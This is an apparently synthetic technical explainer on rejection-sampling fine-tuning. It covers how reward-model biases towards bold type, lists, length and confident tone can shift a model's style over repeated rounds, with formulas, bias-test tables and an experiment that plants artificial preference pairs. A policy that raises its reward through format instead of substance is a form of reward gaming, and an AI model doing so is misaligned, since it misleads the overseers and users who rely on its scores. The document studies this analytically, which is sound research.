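# How a model's style drifts when it is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own best-scored answers

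## Training a model on its own highest-scored answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on a selection of its own answers. For each prompt, developers have the model write several answers, score them automatically, and train the model on the best one. They often repeat this cycle several times, each time sampling answers from the newly trained model. The method is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as widely used and poorly documented, and lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the systems built with it.

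The name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics. A statistician who cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and discards the samples that fail a test. Here the current language model generates the answers, and the test is usually a score from a second model, the reward model. The score determines which answers become training data, so if long answers, bullet points or a confident tone raise it, each cycle can move the model a little further towards that style.

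### One round, on one prompt

Take the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The model in training, or policy, is a probability distribution over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, with the notation $\pi(y \mid x)$. Sampling from it with some randomness gives a different answer each time. Suppose four samples come out as two plain sentences, a paragraph, a numbered list, and a long answer with headings, bold type and several lists. Suppose also that the reward model gives them 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The best-of-n rule keeps the answer with the highest score among the $n$ candidates:

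$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

The long, formatted answer has the highest of these scores, so the developer discards the other three. The developer can stop there and show the remaining answer to the user. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it doesn't change the model.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning goes on to train the policy on the winner as if it were a model answer from a human expert. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, derives it from next-token prediction, the same objective that developers use in pretraining. For $M$ prompts with one winner each, it is

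$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^{*}_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y^{*}_{i,<t}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y^{*}_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the winning answer to prompt $i$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $T_i$ is the answer's length. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the winner, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

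The loss formula has one term per token, and the symbol that opens a heading counts as much as the word "caffeine". The long answer may have scored highest because it alone mentioned morning light, but the model still trains on its headings because the loss doesn't separate the reason for the high score from the rest of the answer.

After training on thousands of prompts, the developer returns to the sleep question and samples four more answers from the updated model. Perhaps two of them now have headings, up from one before. Each round consists of sampling, selection and fine-tuning, so in the next round the developer selects from these new answers.

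### Where the scores come from

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark for the one that a human annotator preferred. To learn a score from such choices, developers assume that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

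$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If both answers have the same score, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If one answer scores one point higher, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking it, and at two points higher the chance is 88%. Training minimises $-\log P$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's.

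This loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the sleep question would not change the loss, so the training does not determine whether a 0.7 on that question is better than a 0.6 on a coding question. Lambert describes an alternative to the per-prompt rule in which the developer keeps the highest-scored answers across all prompts. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five include two answers to one prompt and none to another. This method relies on comparing scores across prompts, which the reward model was not trained to make comparable.

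The loss does not depend on why the annotator preferred an answer, so a reward model can lower it by responding to any property that tends to accompany the chosen answers. If the longer answers in the preference data were mostly the more complete ones, the model can fit the data by responding to completeness, length, or some mixture. The difference hardly affects its fit on those pairs, but it matters once the policy writes long answers that are incomplete. Patel gives an extreme case in which a reward model trained only on good answers, having learned to distinguish them by their formatting, could give a high score to well-formatted nonsense. He calls this thought experiment hyperbolic, and it has no measurement behind it. The RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's text, makes the milder point that a reward model is at best a proxy for what people want.

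Best-of-n selection is a demanding use of such a proxy, because all the candidates come from one policy answering one prompt and may differ little in substance. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports how often its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on the paper's own helpfulness test set. Agreement was 80.7% where the annotators had called one answer significantly better, but 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Some of the low agreement on close pairs comes from the labels, since annotators also agree less with one another on them. Still, the figures show that the reward model may have little basis for choosing between answers that are about equally good. Even a slight bias towards lists or length can then decide which answer is selected, though the figures do not show that style explains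 the model's choices in these cases.

For mathematics and programming, developers often do not need a learned score. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) filtered answers with a verifier, an automatic check that gives 1 to a correct solution and 0 to an incorrect one. Terse and rambling solutions both get 1 if they are correct, so the check does not score style directly. Style can still change indirectly, because if a model's longer solutions are right more often, they will make up a larger share of what passes. The verifier also does not check the reasoning. When Singh and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, they got many more solutions that reached the right result by wrong steps. Results from a pipeline with a verifier are therefore weak evidence about how a learned reward model would change the style of chat answers, and vice versa.

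### Named variants and close relatives

The repeated cycle comes from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration with a program for the board game Hex. A slow tree search found better moves than a neural network could pick on its own. The network was then trained to imitate the search, and the improved network made the next search stronger. With language models, best-of-n sampling can replace the tree search, and "expert iteration" now covers any repeated cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning in which each round starts from the updated model.

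Anthony and colleagues argue that the speed of learning depends on the gap between the network and the improved expert, and on how much of that gap the network closes when it imitates the expert. Style drift can be analyzed the same way. Selection creates a gap between the average answer and the average winner, for example in length, and fine-tuning determines how much of that gap the policy closes. If the fine-tuning is very light, the policy will change little even when the reward model scores lists much higher than other answers.

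RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is close to the plain procedure above. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample a batch of prompts, keep the best of $K$ answers to each, fine-tune the current model on those answers, and repeat until the reward stops rising. They describe the model as learning repeatedly from its own best-of-$K$ policy. That description also fits best-of-n distillation, the wider family of methods that train a policy until a single sample from it resembles the output of best-of-n. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods, and others train toward the same target with different losses.

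Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) changes the selection rule by keeping every answer whose score exceeds a threshold. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to machine translation, so one source sentence could contribute several translations or none. They raised the threshold in steps, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fine-tuned again on each smaller set before drawing new samples. To keep the model from drifting too far, they also trained on the original human translations that passed the same threshold.

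Singh and colleagues simplified ReST into ReST-EM, which leaves out the human data and uses the verifier. It also starts each round of fine-tuning from the original base model instead of the latest one. They found that this gave comparable results on the target tasks and transferred much better to other tasks. Restarting only partly protects against style drift, because the training answers still come from the latest model and can pass its habits on to the next one.

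A more direct restraint is a penalty on distance from the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the new policy and the initial policy $\pi_0$ is zero when the two are identical, and it grows large when the new policy often gives answers that $\pi_0$ would almost never have given. Dong and colleagues include a penalty based on it as an option in RAFT. Before ranking the answers, they take the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the current policy and its probability under $\pi_0$, and subtract $\beta$ times this log ratio from the answer's reward. A high-scoring answer can therefore rank below others if the current policy is much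 more likely to write it than $\pi_0$ was.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a close relative that trains on pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization (2023)* presented it as a way to learn from preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with a policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

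$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Basic DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO samples new answers from the current policy each round, has a reward model or judge mark a preferred and a rejected one, and trains on those pairs. It has the same feedback loop as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but it also trains on the rejected answers. When the preferred answer has headings and the rejected one has none, the DPO loss directly raises the probability of the first relative to the second, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains only on the preferred answer. The two methods may well change style by different amounts under the same reward model, so a measurement from one is not an estimate for the other.

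### Style drift, and what "compounding" can mean

A style feature is any surface property of an answer that one can measure, such as its token count, whether it contains a list, or how much confidence it expresses. Style drift is the change in the average of such a feature from one version of the policy to another, on a fixed set of prompts. For a feature $f$ and a prompt set $X$, the drift from the initial policy to the policy after round $k$ is

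$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid x)} f(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} f(y)\Big]$$

The prompts have to stay the same because harder prompts would lengthen the average answer even if the model had not changed.

KL divergence can't replace this measurement because it doesn't show what changed. If the share of answers with a list rises from 20% to 60% on some prompt, the two shares imply a KL divergence of at least 0.38 (in natural-log units) on that prompt. But a change in the facts the model cites could produce the same divergence without changing the share of lists.

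Writers often describe drift over repeated training as "compounding", which can refer to any of three patterns. If answers average 300 tokens at the start, a single-round shift might take them to 330 in one round. In an accumulating shift, later rounds add to the earlier ones, as in 300, 330, 360, 390, though the additions may shrink, as in 300, 330, 350, 360. In an accelerating shift, each round adds more than the one before, as in 300, 330, 390, 510. Only the accelerating shift resembles compound interest, and observing it requires at least three successive versions of the policy, including the starting one. Comparing only the first and last models does not show whether the drift accumulated steadily, accelerated, or happened in one large jump.

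Accumulating and accelerating drift also need different causes. Drift can accumulate if each round samples from the already shifted policy and the selector still favours further change in the same direction. For drift to accelerate, something must strengthen that push as training proceeds, possibly a reward model that grows less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Touvron and colleagues warn that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" in that situation, so they gathered new preference data before each tuning round. Even so, lower accuracy would speed up the drift only if the errors leaned towards the favoured style. Drift can also slow, because once all four answers to the sleep question have headings, the winner will have headings whatever the reward model prefers, and selection can push that feature no further on that prompt.

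Drift can make answers better or worse, depending on the question. The RLHF Book gives two answers to the sleep question. The simple one, in the style of an early language model, is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings and lists, but it also includes advice on what to do when lying awake and when to see a clinician, and many readers would prefer it. The same headings and lists would be a nuisance in an answer about the boiling point of water. A rise in average length or in the share of lists counts against a training run only if the answers did not improve enough to justify it, and a token count alone does not measure that improvement.

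## Testing which styles the reward model favours

Before collecting any training answers, a developer can check whether the reward model's scores depend on style. The basic tool is a matched pair: two answers to one prompt that share their content and differ in a single style feature, such as bold type. The developer scores both answers and counts how often the styled one scores higher. Over $N$ pairs, with a tie counting as half a win, the win rate is

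$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{N}$$

A win rate of 50% means the feature doesn't consistently raise or lower scores. At 90%, best-of-n selection will usually keep the answer with the feature when the candidates are otherwise alike, and at 10% it will usually discard it.

Making the pairs takes most of the work. Bold type is easy to remove, because deleting the asterisks that mark it leaves the words unchanged. Turning a list into prose means rewriting sentences, and if the rewriting is clumsy, the prose version may score lower for that reason. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a feature from answers that already had it and compared each original with its edited copy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared two rewrites instead. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then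 rewrote the result to remove it. Any traces that rewriting leaves should then appear in both versions.

Even this doesn't guarantee that the two answers differ only in style. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise also mentions thirty minutes of daily activity and lower cortisol. A reward model might favour it for the added detail, so a win rate from such pairs partly reflects content as well as length.

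The number of pairs limits what a win rate can show. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error for 200 independent pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

and 1.96 times that is about 7 percentage points. An unbiased reward model would therefore score between 43% and 57% in roughly 95 of 100 such tests. With 100 pairs the margin grows to 10 points, and getting it down to 3 points takes more than 1,000 pairs. Someone who tests twenty features should also expect about one false alarm.

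The win rate also ignores the size of the effect. If bold type added 0.01 to every score, the bold version would win every pair. The four answers to the sleep question had scores from 0.2 to 0.7, with gaps of at least 0.1, so a bonus of 0.01 would never have changed the winner, but a bonus of 0.3 could have. It makes sense to report the average score difference next to the win rate, along with the usual gap between candidates for the same prompt.

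### Bold type, lists and emoji

Zhang and colleagues first posted their work in September 2024, and the models they tested are now old, but it is still a useful starting point because they ran the same test on several features and several kinds of scorer. They drew prompts from LMSYS-Arena, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and generated answers with seven open models. They made 200 pairs for each feature, and the table gives the percentage in which the styled version won. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure, here are...".

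| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise Llama-3-8B model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 85 |
| Zephyr-Beta (score derived from a DPO model) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 21 |
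| OffsetBias (Bradley-Terry) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 30.5 |

Six of the seven scorers favoured bold type by far more than sampling error could explain. For the other features, the direction of the bias depends on the scorer. FsfairX preferred the version with emoji in only 15% of pairs, while Skywork-Critic preferred it in 97.25%. ArmoRM's rates of 50.5% for lists and 55% for emoji are compatible with no bias. The paper sometimes counts only rates above 50% as bias, but Zephyr preferred affirmative openings in only 21% of pairs, which would affect selection just as much by removing them.

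The list column needs some caution. The summary gives 75.75% for GPT-4 Turbo and 50% for Zephyr, but Zhang and colleagues also publish a breakdown into wins, ties and losses, which implies 71% and 82%. The Zephyr discrepancy is large enough to change the conclusion for that model.

The researchers also looked for cases where formatting outweighed content. In one, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem and chose the more rigorous one. When the researchers added bold type to the weaker solution, GPT-4 chose that one instead. They give two such cases, which are enough to show that formatting can change GPT-4's choice but not to show how often it does.

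### What the reward model learns from its data

A reward model can learn to favour formatting only if something in its training rewards it. Zhang and colleagues counted features in the preferred and rejected answers of four preference datasets. Each cell below gives the figure for the preferred answers first.

| Dataset | Who chose | Average words | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
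| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| LMSYS-Arena | Humans | 192 / 160 | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 |

In all four datasets, the preferred answers were longer and more often contained bold type and lists. The gap in bold type is widest in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares other models' answers with its own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 generally favours these features more than humans do. The counts can't establish that, because the datasets contain different prompts and different models' answers. AlpacaEval covers 258 models, and if the weaker ones used less bold type, the preferred answers would contain more of it even if the judge ignored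 formatting. The matched pairs confirm that GPT-4 Turbo favours bold type, but no humans judged the same pairs.

The gaps in UltraFeedback are smaller, although GPT-4 labelled it too. There GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average decided the winner. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these qualities separately reduced the influence of format. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by labelling the same answers both ways.

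Their injection experiment gives more direct evidence about training data. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose quality scores clearly differed and removed those that contained the feature under study. They then added a few artificial pairs in which the styled version was always preferred, trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the mixture, and ran the matched-pair test.

| Artificial pairs added | Bold win rate (%) | List win rate (%) |
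|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

Each row is for one feature added alone. If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs, which was enough to raise lists from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, lists reached 77.5% and bold type 88%. Most differences between neighbouring rows are within sampling error, but the rise from the first row to the later ones is larger.

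The design makes the result look somewhat more alarming than it is. The researchers had removed the feature from the rest of the data, so the reward model could learn about it only from the artificial pairs, with no badly written lists among the rejected answers to counteract the preference. They also built the artificial pairs by the same procedure as the test pairs, so the reward model may partly have learned to recognise that kind of edit. The experiment does show that a feature can be rare in the training data and still strongly affect scores.

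Ordinary data can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without deleting the formatted answers, it favoured bold type in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives the same two figures for a standard Bradley-Terry model, but describes training data with injected pairs. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree to the decimal on both features, so it is safer to count this as one measurement.

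### Whether newer models have the same biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on a later public dataset, Skywork version 0.2, and three proprietary language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. They report that the models favoured the structured version, usually a list, 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists was about as strong as in the older tests, but the preference for length was much weaker.

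Length bias has since reversed in some models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each school mathematics problem in the test had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, with and without the padding.

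An older model based on DeBERTa chose short correct answers no more often than chance but often chose padded correct ones, so its apparent skill at recognising correct mathematics came from a preference for length. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with one of these newer models could therefore make answers shorter, at least on mathematics.

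The same study reports that reward models also raise or lower an answer's score according to how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. A test of single features such as bold type could miss this broader sensitivity to style. Developers can easily cover the simple features by counting them, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does for characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text.

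### Length within a prompt and across prompts

Length can be measured for any answer, so researchers often plot reward against length for thousands of answers instead of using matched pairs. Shen, Zheng and colleagues did this in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) for 4,000 answers from one model and found that longer answers tended to score higher. Such a plot combines answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

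The correlation between length and score can be positive across all answers but negative within each prompt. In an invented example, three answers to "What is the boiling point of water?" have 20, 40 and 60 tokens and score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Three answers to the sleep question have 200, 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The correlation is +0.79 across all six answers but −1 within each prompt, so best-of-3 would pick the shortest answer to each question.

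The general relation is the law of total covariance. For reward $r$ and length $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\bar r(x),\, \bar\ell(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ and $\bar\ell(x)$ are the average reward and length of the answers to prompt $x$. The first term is the average relation within a prompt, and it is the one that matters when the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt. The second depends on whether prompts with long answers also have high average scores.

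That second term is largely arbitrary because Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also notes. Adding 1 to all three boiling-point scores would change the pooled correlation in the example from +0.79 to −0.97 without changing either best-of-3 choice. Fein and colleagues conclude that a correction that removes the pooled correlation may not remove length bias from best-of-n.

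The pooled correlation between length and score still matters when a developer selects answers across prompts or keeps those above a fixed score. If it is positive, the training set can fill with answers to questions that call for long replies, even if length and score are unrelated among answers to the same question.

A single coefficient also can't show how the effect of length changes as answers get longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to predict reward from length alone. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for long ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. If the same curve holds among answers to the same prompt, a policy that writes brief answers would be pushed strongly towards longer ones, and the push would weaken as its answers grew. But the curve doesn't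 separate the effect of padding from that of useful content, because longer answers may also have been more complete.

Human choices offer a partial check on that. Zhao and colleagues split their test data by whether people had chosen the longer answer, which they had in 58% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer would get all of those pairs right and all the others wrong. Reporting the two accuracies separately would reveal this, whereas the overall accuracy of 58% makes the rule look slightly better than chance. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a harder test from 1,000 pairs, taken from a chatbot comparison site, in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A low score on this test is hard to interpret alone, because even a reward model that used length sensibly would lose accuracy on pairs selected this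 way. The score needs to be compared with accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer answer.

All these measurements depend on which answers are tested. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a reward model's reliance on length depends on both the model and the set of answers, and can change when the policy starts writing differently. The most relevant test therefore uses several answers per prompt from the policy that the developer is about to train.

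### Confident tone

Hedging is harder to test than formatting because it carries information. "I'm not entirely sure" is useful in front of a wrong answer and a distraction in front of one the model has good reason to give, so a 50% win rate isn't the right target. Fein and colleagues propose an order instead. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for an added expression of uncertainty, a reward model that can do the task should satisfy

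$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Being right comes first, and among wrong answers the hedged one should score higher than the confident one.

They tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. All five reward models significantly favoured the direct wrong answer over the hedged wrong answer, which reverses the last part of the order. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average, so in some cases they scored a direct wrong answer above it.

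In best-of-n selection, this would remove hedges from both right and wrong answers. But the evidence comes from one fixed phrase attached to short answers, and chat answers express doubt in more varied ways, such as by limiting a claim to certain cases. A reward model might score "this usually helps adults with mild insomnia" quite differently from an opening apology.

Fein and colleagues also adapted a second design from Leng and colleagues (2025), who attached confidence ratings to answers and recorded how the reward changed. They appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest, to see whether high confidence wins more often on problems where the reward model can identify the correct answer. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, because a reward model that favours confidence only when it is justified would do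 little harm. Testing affirmative openings such as "Sure!" doesn't measure this, because they express willingness to help rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

A reward model's bias against hedging may not show up in the policy trained on it. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, against one of the reward models that had failed Fein and colleagues' test. When they left the reward unmodified, the policy's expressed confidence stayed at its starting level. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning might behave differently, but the result suggests that a matched-pair test alone is not enough to predict drift. Selection can remove a hedge only if some of the policy's candidate answers omit it.

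### When a preference is legitimate

Many readers prefer a list when the content is a list, and a reward model should reflect that. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human annotators on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, the lowest figure for any of the five features. Disagreement was above 50% for vague answers and for technical jargon. The models' strong bias towards lists therefore mostly matched people's preferences, at least on the short, single-sentence questions that the researchers used to test structure.

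Lamparth and colleagues also found a preference for structured answers in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Some of that preference may reflect better content in the structured answers, since these were not matched pairs. Lamparth and colleagues note that length, too, can be a proxy for several things at once.

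The Bradley-Terry formula adds a complication that win rates conceal. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the bold version of every answer, and that the reward model learns this perfectly. It will then give the bold version an advantage of

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

on every pair, and the bold version will win 100% of the time. A win rate near 100% can therefore come from an accurate record of a mild preference. To tell whether the model exaggerates, one has to convert the score difference back into a probability with $\sigma$ and compare that with the share of people who chose the styled version. ArmoRM's 98% for bold type doesn't reveal which case applies.

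Even an accurate reward model can cause drift. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead, so if two candidates are otherwise equal and 60% of annotators prefer bold type, the bold answer enters the training set every time, even though 40% preferred plain text. Zhang and colleagues make a related argument that even if people do like some formatting, a policy can add bold type more easily than it can improve its content, so training may raise the score mainly through format. Whether it does depends on how much the candidates differ in quality as well as in style, and on how many the developer draws.

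## How far style shifts with more candidates and more rounds

Suppose the policy's answers to the sleep question average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 120, and that reward and length have a correlation of 0.4. If the developer draws four candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward, the kept answers will average about 349 tokens. The short formula behind this figure can be extended to several rounds to estimate how much drift to expect if the reward model never changes.

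### The shift in one round

Assume that reward and the style feature are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average of one rises or falls in a straight line with the other. Write $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ for the feature's mean and standard deviation, $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for those of the reward, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two. The feature value of any answer then splits into a part that goes with the reward and a remainder $\varepsilon$ that is unrelated to it:

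$$f = \mu_f + \rho\,\sigma_f\,\frac{r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} + \varepsilon$$

Best-of-n selects on reward alone, so the remainder still averages zero among the winners. The reward itself rises by $e_n$ standard deviations, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The feature's mean therefore moves by

$$\Delta = \rho\,\sigma_f\,e_n$$

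The value of $e_n$ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.34 for sixty-four. With four candidates, the shift in the example is $0.4 \times 120 \times 1.03 \approx 49$ tokens.

Both $\rho$ and $\sigma_f$ refer to answers to the same prompt, because the larger spread of lengths across prompts would exaggerate the shift. A correlation of 0.4 is plausible. In one test, Fein and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.37 between reward and length, and 0.44 after applying a correction to the reward. These figures cover a whole test set rather than answers to a single prompt, so they are only a rough guide to the size of $\rho$.

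Each extra candidate shifts style less than the one before. In the example, going from four to eight adds 19 tokens, and going from eight to sixteen adds 16, although the second step requires twice as many extra answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the same diminishing returns for reward. Under the normal assumption, the reward gain and the style shift are both proportional to $e_n$, so a developer who draws fewer candidates reduces both by the same proportion.

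### How far the whole policy moves

Length is one property among many, and best-of-n changes the probability of every answer. To see by how much, rank all the policy's possible answers to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be the share that score no higher than a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ candidates must all score lower. With four candidates, the very best answers become almost four times as likely as before, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners:

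$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-4 this comes to 0.64, and for best-of-64 to 3.17.

Many papers used this expression as an exact value until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes a continuum of possible answers, so the same answer is never drawn twice. The paper's counterexample is a policy that gives one of two answers with equal probability. The best-of-n policy can at most give the better answer every time, so its KL divergence from the original policy never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

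The formula is close to exact when no single answer has a probability above some small $\delta$ and $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. One-word answers do not meet this condition, but chat answers of several hundred tokens usually should when $n$ is small, because the policy rarely writes the same long text twice.

The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route and adds one for the reverse divergence, which averages over the original policy's answers instead of the winners. The reverse bound is $n - 1 - \log n$, or about 59 for best-of-64. It is much larger because best-of-64 almost never returns answers from the lower-scoring half of the original policy's output.

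Neither number measures style. With a KL divergence of 0.64, average length in the example could change by anything from zero to about 135 tokens, because the mean of a normally distributed feature can move by at most $\sigma_f\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The correlation determines where in that range the shift falls.

### Repeating the round

Let $F(r)$ be the share of the original policy's answers to a prompt that score at most $r$. The best of $n$ candidates scores at most $r$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(r)^n$. Now suppose that fine-tuning is exact, so that single samples from the new policy have the same distribution as the winners. The next round starts from $F^n$ and raises it to the power $n$ again:

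$$F \;\rightarrow\; F^{\,n} \;\rightarrow\; \left(F^{\,n}\right)^n = F^{\,n^2} \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; F^{\,n^T}$$

After $T$ rounds of fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ answers, the policy matches a single best-of-$n^T$ selection from the original policy in both style and reward. For example, three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64. This equivalence requires the same reward model in every round and fine-tuning that exactly reproduces the distribution of selected answers.

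*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this identity. The method is a form of best-of-n distillation, with a different loss from plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In its iterative version, the policy learns to imitate the best-of-n output of an "anchor", a copy of the policy that the developer updates periodically. Sessa and colleagues tested this version on news summarisation, updating the anchor every 1,000 training steps, and compared runs with $n = 2$ and $n = 4$ against runs with a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target.

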